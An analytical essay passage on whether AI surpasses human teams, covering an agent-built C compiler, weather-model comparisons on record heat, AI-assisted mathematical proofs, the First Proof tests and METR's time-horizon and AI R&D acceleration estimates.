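AI agents can also build a large program almost by themselves. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026 by the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. They worked for two weeks without internet access and produced 100,000 lines of code. The model fees were just under $20,000, which Carlini calls a fraction of what it would have cost him to write the compiler himself.

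The natural comparison is with GCC, a free compiler that programmers have developed since the 1980s. The new compiler looks close to GCC on test scores, passing 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including one of GCC's own. It can also build the Linux operating system for three types of processor, and widely used programs such as the database PostgreSQL.

GCC works far better in practice. Programs built by the new compiler with all its optimisations on run less efficiently than programs built by GCC with all optimisations off. The new compiler can't build every project, and its tools for the last steps of producing a program were still unreliable. On common PC processors, it also relies on GCC for a small piece of code that starts Linux, because that code has to fit into 32 kilobytes and the agents' version took up more than 60.

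The agents needed GCC during development too. When they began compiling Linux, all 16 kept running into the same bug and overwriting one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by having GCC compile most of the Linux files and the new compiler compile the rest. If Linux then failed to run, the fault had to involve the smaller group of files, so different agents could work on different bugs. Carlini left writing the compiler's code to the agents and spent most of his effort on the tests and feedback that kept them on track.

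Maintenance was already difficult after two weeks, because new features and fixes often broke things that already worked. Carlini tried hard to remove several of the remaining limitations but did not fully succeed. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a review by Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler system. Lattner was generally impressed but compared the result to "a competent textbook implementation" that a strong team of undergraduates might write.

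A human team likely couldn't have built this compiler for $20,000, so at that budget the agents probably beat people. But their compiler didn't come close to the ones people have built over decades. The limits Carlini found were those of Opus 4.6, and they may not last. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, could write a working compiler, but not one that could compile any large real project. The inference engine that Opus 5.5 later wrote beat SGLang, while the compiler had lost its comparison with existing human-built software.

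### Right once and right every time

A system in use may have to do the same easy job thousands of times. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

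The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and they could answer at least one question in every family of questions. But when a family counted only if the model was consistently right, their average fell to 85.8%. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

A drop of this size is roughly what small, scattered errors would produce. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right 0.97⁴, or 89%, of the time. For a job with 50 such steps, the figure is 22%. If the system can detect each error and retry that step once, the figure rises to about 96%.

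Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries, so these error rates don't apply to easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so models should make fewer of these mistakes in text-only jobs. People make careless mistakes too, and a comparison with them would have to count theirs the same way.

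Reliability on easy cases can outweigh skill on hard ones. Suppose an AI solves 90% of hard cases and 97% of easy ones, while a person solves 60% of hard cases and 99.5% of easy ones. If 5% of the work is hard, the AI gets about 3.4% of all cases wrong and the person about 2.5%. If 10% is hard, the AI gets 3.7% wrong and the person about 4.5%. On a benchmark of only hard cases, the AI would score far higher than the person, regardless of which mix a workplace has.

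Long tasks raise the same problem. METR's best-known measure of progress is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Margondai and colleagues warn that unsupervised work needs reliability far higher than 50%, and they cite an analysis by Toby Ord in which the success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer. If that pattern holds, an AI that completes half of all ten-hour tasks would complete 80% of tasks that take about three hours, and would reach 99% only on tasks that take about nine minutes.

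### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasting shows how well a test can predict usefulness. A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid, starts from an estimate of the current weather and solves equations for how air, heat and moisture will move. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has developed one of the world's leading models, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), over several decades. A learned model is a neural network trained on about forty years of past weather, and it can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor.

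Both kinds of model forecast the same places and times, and forecasters then compare the predictions with what happened. A common measure is the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared difference between the forecast and the actual value. Daily forecasting is a blind test, like the protein contest CASP, but new observations arrive every few hours. Researchers who want larger samples usually rerun the models on a past year that wasn't in the training data.

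ECMWF began running its own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), in February 2025. On 1 July it added an ensemble version, which produces 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible weather. ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20% over physics-based models on measures including surface temperature. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* reports gains of up to 25%, but worse forecasts high in the atmosphere. Clare, Hahner and colleagues, in *Implementation of AIFS v2*, report that the second version, from May 2026, predicts wave heights with about 10% less error than the IFS, ECMWF's physics-based model.

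These wins are over a strong system that is still improving. According to ECMWF, a recent IFS upgrade reduced the number of large errors in its ensemble forecasts of surface temperature and wind by about 10% across the northern middle and high latitudes. But, as with AlphaFold 2, people designed the winning system, so the comparison is still between human-built systems.

The AIFS also depends on its rival, because its forecasts start from the IFS's estimate of the current weather, as ECMWF explains in its notes on the May upgrade. When ECMWF prepared a new version of the IFS, Clare and colleagues found that the changed starting data raised the old AIFS's errors in surface temperature by up to 20%. They retrained the AIFS on data from the new version, and ECMWF upgraded both systems on the same day. A test on a fixed set of past weather would not have revealed the problem. Other researchers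 have begun to build models that forecast directly from observations, which could remove this dependence.

### Record-breaking heat

Extreme weather matters most to many users, and the evidence about it has been the most disputed. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested several learned models on weather from 2018 and 2020. They counted a heat record whenever a place was hotter than it had ever been in the same calendar month between 1979 and 2017. Across all weather, most of the learned models did better than HRES, the IFS's high-resolution single forecast. For record heat, cold and wind, HRES did better at almost every forecast length. The more a new record exceeded the old one, the further the learned models fell short.

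Zhang and colleagues' main comparison used only the occasions when a record occurred. A model that forecast record heat every day would never miss a record, and this measure wouldn't penalise its false alarms. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues knew about the problem and ran a second test on occasions when a model had forecast a record. HRES also performed better in that test.

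*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) then scored HRES and three learned models in several ways on the same forecasts for 2022. Zhang was also the lead author of the earlier paper. HRES generally won when the scoring counted only records that actually occurred. On a measure that also penalises false alarms, it did considerably worse than all three learned models on longer forecasts. The table gives the published rates per 100 heat records that occurred, rounded to whole numbers.

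| Model | Records forecast | Correct | False alarms | Missed records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 152 | 53 | 99 | 47 |
| GraphCast (learned) | 60 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Aurora (learned) | 38 | 27 | 11 | 73 |
| Pangu-Weather (learned) | 37 | 18 | 18 | 82 |

Which model is better depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is to the user. Compared with Aurora, HRES missed 26 fewer records and gave 88 more false alarms. HRES is therefore better if a missed record does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. A health service might prefer HRES because missing a heatwave would lead to deaths. Aurora might suit a business that shuts down at every warning.

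Users can partly adjust for these differences. Biegert and colleagues found that all the models' forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes, and that the scores differed mainly because HRES predicted extremes more often. A user of Aurora could compensate by issuing a warning whenever its forecast came close to a record. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) corrects each model's forecasts statistically before scoring them, and concludes that learned models usually have more potential to predict extremes than physics-based models.

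Learned models do especially badly on record-breaking weather when they produce a single forecast. Their training usually rewards them for predicting the average of the likely outcomes, and an average is seldom extreme. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares ensembles, which give a probability for each outcome. It uses the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability of an event and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 30% forecast of a record scores 0.49 if the record occurs and 0.09 if it doesn't.

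In forecasts of record heat three days ahead, the learned model WeatherNext 2 had a Brier score (lower is better) 24% below that of the physics-based IFS ensemble. Weather services usually correct such physics-based forecasts statistically before issuing them, and a simple correction of this kind lowered the IFS's score by 14%. Against the corrected version, WeatherNext 2's lead was about 12%. The correction also brought the IFS roughly level with WeatherNext 2 on another measure, the share of actual records that were hotter than every forecast in the ensemble. That share was 39% to 45% for the uncorrected IFS, 9% to 16% for the corrected IFS, and 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2.

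Even the record of past weather is uncertain at this level of detail. ECMWF has two estimates of past conditions on a global grid. For 2022, one contains 795,818 heat records and the other 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. When Wessel and colleagues judged forecasts against the first estimate, WeatherNext 2 and another learned model, WeatherGen, clearly won, but both had been tuned on that estimate. Against the second, the results were mixed. The best tiebreaker was data from 5,778 weather stations, on which neither model had been directly trained. There, WeatherNext 2 beat the uncorrected IFS by 10% at three days ahead and by 19% at three and a half.

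Based on the station results, the best learned ensembles probably now predict record heat better than the physics-based ensemble did in 2022. This does not establish a lead on extremes in general. Wessel and colleagues studied only one variable in one year, and ECMWF has since increased the resolution of its ensemble. Biegert and colleagues cite several studies in which learned models persistently underestimated cyclone intensity.

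### When a score can stand in for use

A weather model's test score is a good guide to how useful its forecasts will be, because users want accurate temperatures and future weather resembles the past weather used in the test. A computer-checked proof is also reliable in use, since it needs no further testing once the checker accepts it. Test results are a much less certain guide when the test measures a substitute for what users need. Tests of a code change check only some of what the program does, and future programmers will have to work with the parts that weren't tested. Anthropic's April experiment used small models in place of a commercial one, and the idea that its researchers tried on Claude Sonnet 4 brought no measurable gain.

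An organisation can measure this gap by running a new system beside the old one, as ECMWF does with the AIFS and the IFS. For the inference engine, a company could send copies of real requests to both engines for six months while customers received only SGLang's answers. During that time it could switch to a different AI model, install new processors, pay outsiders to attack both engines, and record the hours its engineers spent on each. If the new engine still earned more after those costs, the company would have good reason to switch. But it still wouldn't know whether SGLang's developers could have built something better in the same six months.

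## What humans have not done and what they could not do

Judging whether SGLang's developers could have built something better means assessing work that nobody did. The claim that AI will outperform anything a human team could build requires the same kind of judgment in every field. "Could" has several meanings here, and each needs different evidence.

One claim is that AI has beaten every result people have produced so far, which a comparison with the best existing work can show. Another is that AI has beaten what a particular team would achieve with a stated budget, such as ten specialists working for a year. The best way to check this is to hire the team, and the next best is to estimate its result from how fast the team was improving. The most ambitious claim is that AI has beaten every result people could ever reach, with any amount of time and money. No experiment or search of past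 work can establish this, but a mathematical proof sometimes can.

### Proofs that nobody can do better

Suppose someone has to put five cards in order by comparing two at a time. The cards can start in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so six comparisons can produce at most 2⁶ = 64 sets of outcomes, too few to tell 120 orders apart. Every method therefore needs at least seven comparisons in the worst case, including methods nobody has thought of. A known method never needs more than seven, so no person or AI can find one with a lower worst case.

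Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta proved a similar limit for checkers in 2007. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, too many to examine one by one. They worked backwards from finished games to find the correct result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forwards from the start until play reached those positions. To prove that a player can always get at least a draw, the search needs only one good move for that player at each turn, but it has to cover every reply by the opponent. The search proved this for both players, so perfect play by both ends in a draw.

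No opponent can beat a program that follows this proof, though a person could still draw with it. The proof doesn't show how to win most often against opponents who make mistakes, so another program might do better in a tournament against weak players. A proof of optimality applies only to the rules and the measure of success it assumes.

Taken literally, the claim that AI will outperform anything a human team could build is also false for checkers, because people built a checkers program that no future AI can beat. Supporters of the claim could reasonably answer that they mean tasks with room for improvement, but it is often unclear how much room there is. In the kissing problem, for example, mathematicians proved in 1979 that at most 240 spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size in eight dimensions, and they knew an arrangement that reaches this limit. AlphaEvolve's arrangement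 of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions came without a proof that it was optimal, so it was known only to be better than any other published result. The best upper bound at the time was 868, so the record could have been optimal or as many as 275 spheres too low.

A benchmark cannot measure differences in ability beyond what a perfect score requires. A system that barely solves all ten problems on a test gets the same 100% as a mathematician who could have solved ten much harder ones.

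### The Riemann hypothesis

Among existing human results, long-open problems have the most effort behind them. The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859, and mathematicians have written hundreds of papers and books about its consequences. Their effort is closer than any benchmark to the rival that Genewein and colleagues describe, which is a group of tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. The comparison is inexact because nobody coordinated the mathematicians, most of them worked on other things, and nobody counted their hours.

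The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how far the number of primes below *x* can stray from a predicted value. Under the hypothesis, all the relevant zeros have real part 1/2, and the error in the prediction is at most about *x*^(1/2), ignoring smaller factors. In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof that no zeros have a real part above 7/8, which limits the error to about *x*^(7/8). For primes below 10¹⁶, that limit is roughly 10¹⁴, compared with 10⁸ under the hypothesis.

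On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis. He had found the proof with Claude, and it also covers a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. It is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, writes that its 17 million lines are probably more Lean code than people had ever written.

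Lean's users certified the proof the next day, and few comparisons between AI and people have been scored so reliably. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) had reached the same conclusion on the day of the release.

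The checks don't explain the proof. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide, written with AI help, reduces the argument to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms but doesn't prove any of them outright. A shorter Lean version of 76,000 lines, which Rubinstein also checked, followed on November 25.

The proof is the work of a mixed team, and Alpöge's contribution was substantial. He combined two ideas that worked in a simpler setting and guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the full problem. Claude then supplied many of the later steps, and Alpöge wrote that it "far outpaced me near the finish line". The argument also builds on one that Sergei Stepanov devised for a related problem. In an earlier attempt that Anthropic reported, Claude failed to resolve the hypothesis and produced a lesser result. Anthropic's models improve quickly, so that failure doesn't show how much of the later success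 came from Alpöge's guidance.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. The official problem statement allows a proof of blowup to include a smooth outside force on the fluid.

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that such a force can cause a blowup. Puri (2026) reports in *OpenAI Unleashed 10,000 AI Agents on a 90-Year-Old Maths Problem* that OpenAI would not claim the prize. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. If every agent ran the whole time, they worked about 880,000 hours in total. A person working 2,000 hours a year would take about 440 years to work that many hours.

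Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had been working on the problem with Alpöge. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), Buckmaster says OpenAI took up their method after hearing about this unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says the prompts Buckmaster typed into its coding tool in the previous two months could not have influenced its model. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, treats the human research behind the proof as part of the question of what counts as an AI discovery.

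The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute. Someone could hear which method a rival is using without seeing any of the rival's work, and that alone could save a lot of searching. A proof checker can't show where the idea came from, only whether the proof is correct. If Buckmaster is right, people chose the direction of the search and the agents carried it out. The result is much stronger evidence of what AI can do by itself if OpenAI's agents found the method without that help.

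On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger result, a blowup with no outside force. They could not design a force, so they had to find a starting motion that leads to infinite speed through the fluid's own movement. Terence Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*, also describes a similar proof by Buckmaster, Alpöge and Matei Coiculescu for the Euler equations, which leave out friction within the fluid. AI did much of the work on both proofs, and both have versions that a computer can check.

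### Focusing waves and exotic spheres

A wave can focus into a sharp peak at one moment, but it can't stay focused for long. The local smoothing conjecture, from 1991, states how much smoother a wave looks when averaged over time than at a single moment. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) reports that the company's models found a proof on October 18, 2026, and formalized it in Lean the next day.

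The proof also settles two other central conjectures in every dimension, including the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room is needed to turn a needle. People had already shown that local smoothing would imply both. They had also proved local smoothing for waves in two dimensions and, in 2025, the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions. So the field was advancing without AI, though the general case was still open after 35 years.

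In six papers dated December 4, 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. It constructed "exotic" spheres, which can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, so every continuous matching has a crease somewhere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that Lean has checked the main result. Michael Freedman had proved the continuous version of the conjecture in 1982. Mathematicians had since proposed many candidates for exotic spheres, but several turned out to be ordinary.

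### First Proof

These victories came within months of a test that many people read as a human win. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI on research problems whose solutions are unpublished. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the June 2026 round. Mathematicians contributed ten problems that they had solved with proofs of at most eight pages. They first tried the problems on several AI models, with a 30-minute limit, and the final test excluded any problem that one of these models had solved. This made the test somewhat harder for AI than a random sample of research problems.

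The organisers ran four AI systems for up to 24 hours with no human help. At least two expert referees graded each solution without knowing which system had written it, and a solution passed if it needed no more than minor revisions. ProofCouncil, an academic scaffold that mainly used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, solved six of the ten problems. A fault in OpenAI's service prevented it from submitting a solution to a seventh, which Abouzaid and colleagues think it would plausibly have solved. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone and a scaffold from the University of California, Los Angeles, solved five each, and a scaffold from Princeton solved one. Between them, the four systems solved seven problems.

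Some of the failures were crude. On a geometry problem contributed by Larry Guth, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by Guth that contains no such theorem.

No mathematician took the test on which AI was reported to have lost to humans. Abouzaid and colleagues accepted only problems that their contributors had already solved, so the human score was ten out of ten before the test began. Each contributor had worked on a problem in their own field, and most would probably have struggled with the other nine. Nature still reported that the models "didn’t live up to the problem-solving skills of top mathematicians", and Husain went further with the headline *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won*.

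Open problems have the opposite bias. A problem counts as open only until someone solves it, so the human score is zero by definition. Neither kind of test measures how often mathematicians succeed at the problems they attempt.

The time people had spent on a problem was also a poor guide to how difficult it would be for AI. Two mathematicians had worked on a problem about lattices over four to five months, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved it for $11. No system solved Guth's geometry problem, which had taken him about two weeks at a third of his working time.

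The June test covered only systems built on publicly available models, so it didn't measure the best existing AI. In May, an internal OpenAI model had already disproved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős. By October, when First Proof ran its next round, the public models had improved too.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof allowed | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Penalty for wrong answers | None | Negative scores |
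| ProofCouncil | 6 of 10, for $3,186 | 9 of 10, for $1,888 |
| OpenAI's model alone | 5 of 10, for $117 | 7 of 10, for $36 |
| Problems solved by at least one system | 7 | 10 |

First Proof (2026) reports these October results, which do not count faults in citation and writing. Referees judged that only four of the ten solutions from OpenAI's model, then GPT-6 Astra, cited earlier work adequately. A system built on Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, made major errors in every solution. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two rounds into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed. The change in problems also makes the exact size of the improvement uncertain. Still, after October, First Proof was no longer evidence that short research proofs were beyond AI.

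Later scores on the June problems are weaker evidence, because the human solutions have been public since June 10. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a system called Ansatz received a pass on all ten. One pass was for a partial result, and AI verifiers, not human referees, accepted the other nine.

### The problems AI didn't solve

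On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines the release. OpenAI said it had fully solved 63% of the problems, or about 234, and had solved special cases of another 27%. But it had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the full solutions cover about 6% of the problems attempted, and all 372 make up about 9%. An earlier OpenAI announcement had given a success rate of 45%.

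Even 6% is extraordinary for problems that specialists had left open, and the results took an average of only about three hours each of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. Some of the proofs may still turn out to be wrong. OpenAI withdrew three and repaired 14 within days, and only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof.

One correct proof is enough to show that AI solved a problem people hadn't, even if it was the only success in 4,000 attempts. Unreported failures therefore matter less for this claim than for benchmark scores. But estimating how likely AI is to solve the next problem, or claiming that it will solve all of them, requires counting the failures too.

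Failures are easy to overlook because they rarely produce a paper. When a developer announces that its AI has solved a famous problem, it doesn't list the other problems it tried. P versus NP, which asks whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve, was still open in late November 2026. People's failures go unpublished too, so nobody can simply compare AI's 6% with a human success rate.

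Counting failures also takes care. *Viva La Vida* (2026) is unusual in publishing one in detail. An AI prover marked its problem as resolved with the wrong answer, and two AI verifiers found the errors. A third verifier crashed, but the system recorded the crash as a rejection, so the verdict looked unanimous.

Records of what humans have done can also be wrong. A problem is sometimes listed as unsolved only because the person keeping the list hasn't seen the solution. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive said that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model had instead found existing solutions in papers unknown to Thomas Bloom, who maintains the database of these problems. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation".

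### Would people have got there?

In 2026, AI, sometimes with a mathematician's guidance, proved results that generations of mathematicians had not. This doesn't show that people never would have. Fermat's Last Theorem was open for more than 350 years before Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. Anyone who concluded in 1990 that it was beyond human ability would have been proved wrong within a few years.

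The Riemann hypothesis may turn out to be a similar case. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page draft proof without AI and showed it to other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. Williams reports that they were still working through it on November 24. If the draft is correct, Masullo reached the same result at about the same time. If it contains a fatal error, we still don't know whether a person could have proved the hypothesis without AI.

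A crude rule gives a sense of how long people might otherwise have needed. Suppose that a problem's 167 years without a solution are a random fraction of the total time it would have stayed open. The probability that it stays open for at least another *t* years is then

167 / (167 + *t*).

By this rule, people had about a 13% chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis by 2050 and an even chance of needing at least another 167 years. Williams reports that Tao had speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. The rule leaves out everything mathematicians know about the problem, including Masullo's draft. It also assumes that people would have succeeded eventually, so it can't help determine whether they would have found a proof much later or never.

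Supporters of the claim about AI can object that no evidence could show that people would never have done something. They are right about proofs. Every proof is finite, so people could in principle write it down. If one person can write 100 checked lines of Lean a day for 250 days a year, the original proof of the Riemann hypothesis would take 680 person-years to write and the shorter version about three. Finding the argument is the difficult part, and no number of past failures can show that nobody would ever have found it.

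The claim sets an impossible standard because it covers anything a human team could build. Supporters can instead make a narrower claim that evidence could support or refute, such as "no group of mathematicians working without AI would have proved the Riemann hypothesis by 2050". The long record of human failure makes that claim plausible, though a correct proof by Masullo would refute it.

Mathematicians could test such claims on new problems by registering each problem on the day they start work on it, before anyone knows who will solve it. AI systems would get the same problem and a stated budget, and their answers would stay sealed for a year. The organisers would then count each side's successes and failures. This would remove the selection that guaranteed people a perfect score on First Proof and zero on the open problems. The mathematicians would have to work without AI for the whole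 year, and enough willing participants may soon be hard to find.

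## The argument from past wins to general superiority

Supporters of the claim that AI will outperform anything a human team could build don't have to wait a year for sealed answers. They can argue from the record that AI already has. Their best argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI wins a growing share of fair comparisons with people.
2. Those comparisons represent the work that the claim is about.
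3. AI will keep improving.
4. Developers can run many fast copies of an AI, so it can put more effort into a problem than any human team.
5. Therefore AI will outperform anything a human team could build.

The premises could all be true and the conclusion still false, because the conclusion covers every field. If there were 1,000 fields and AI had a 99.9% chance of surpassing all possible human work in each, independently of the others, its chance of doing so in all of them would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The claim as worded is already false for checkers, because a human team has built a program that no opponent can beat. The argument better supports the expectation that AI will win in most fields.

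### Counting the wins

AI did much better on its second attempt at both the DO Challenge and First Proof, and it lost AtCoder's optimisation final in 2025 but won it in 2026. Forecasting is a newer example. Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions about future events, such as who will win an election. Such forecasting questions are blind tests, like CASP's protein predictions.

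Nobody has measured AI's share of wins, though. Doing so would require a list of all fair comparisons, including those developers chose not to publish. Developers like to announce wins, which makes the share look larger, while evaluators make it look smaller when they replace tests that AI has mastered with harder ones. The repeated tests are good evidence that AI is winning more often, but they don't show how often it wins overall.

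### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's time horizons are the most widely cited evidence on the second and third premises. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organization pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to attempt each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, which is two hours.

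METR then runs the AI six times on each task and fits a curve to its results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*).

Here *t* is the length of the task, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the formula gives a 50% success rate. With *b* = 1 and a horizon of eight hours, a model would succeed on 80% of two-hour tasks and 33% of 16-hour tasks. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the AI works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

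In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold each year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

METR needed the new tasks because it was running out of long ones. In January, METR (2026) had raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The next month, it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, as METR's Ajeya Cotra notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

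Kinniment and colleagues also compared models with people directly on coding and optimisation tasks, and the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested. This comparison supports the argument better than the horizon does. A 27-hour horizon means that a model succeeds half the time on tasks that took 27 hours for the people who finished them, so it doesn't show that AI beats people at those tasks.

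The people timed on the tasks are also a much weaker benchmark than a team. They work alone on problems they haven't seen before, and METR likens them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. An engineer who already knows a project could be much faster.

### How uncertain the human timings are

METR treats the length of each task as exactly known, although it may come from only a few attempts, or from an estimate if nobody succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that allowing for this uncertainty widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by 14%. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that some people fail is harder than the times from successful attempts suggest.

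A consistent error in the timings would distort the horizons more. If it were as large as the typical difference between one person and another, it would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true value of a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

The doubling time is much more certain, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the task lengths are wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon is wrong by that factor too, and the growth rate stays the same. At the November pace, a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress.

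Errors that affect long tasks more than short ones could change the estimated growth rate. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short and horizons have grown faster than they appear to have. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and has asked METR for the data. An error that METR corrected in March had made growth look faster than it was. According to METR (2026), the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones.

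### Work that is hard to score

METR's software tasks have clear instructions and automatic scorers, but its November update also included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers rated none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

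The first of these results matters most here, because an evaluation is something a team builds. Its designers have to decide what is worth measuring and foresee how the measurement could mislead. OpenAI has found a similar gap. Its models did worse on real tasks from employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original set.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended work. One likely cause is that reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good results from bad ones. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not have accelerated as much on work whose answers are harder to check.

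A supporter could reply that AI's judgement is improving too, but with a delay. A year ago METR rated models' evaluation designs "clearly below the bar", and it now rates those of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". If open-ended work is only a year or two behind, the second premise will soon be true. But if training on checkable answers does little for other kinds of work, the premise will stay false for much longer. There isn't yet enough evidence to tell which is the case, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. For now, AI's wins are not a representative sample of the work of building new systems.

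### Faster research at Anthropic

Some of the best evidence for continued progress comes from inside Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

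METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprising if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is an Anthropic index that combines many benchmarks, on which progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

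Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says the all-developer figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

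Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said its competitors could use the details to speed up their own work. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted evidence, so the assessment is more credible than a company's account of itself. But readers still have to rely on METR's account of the role AI played.

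Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted its analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have to take the company's word about those too. Mowshowitz also writes that the acceleration is clear only when the data include unreleased models.

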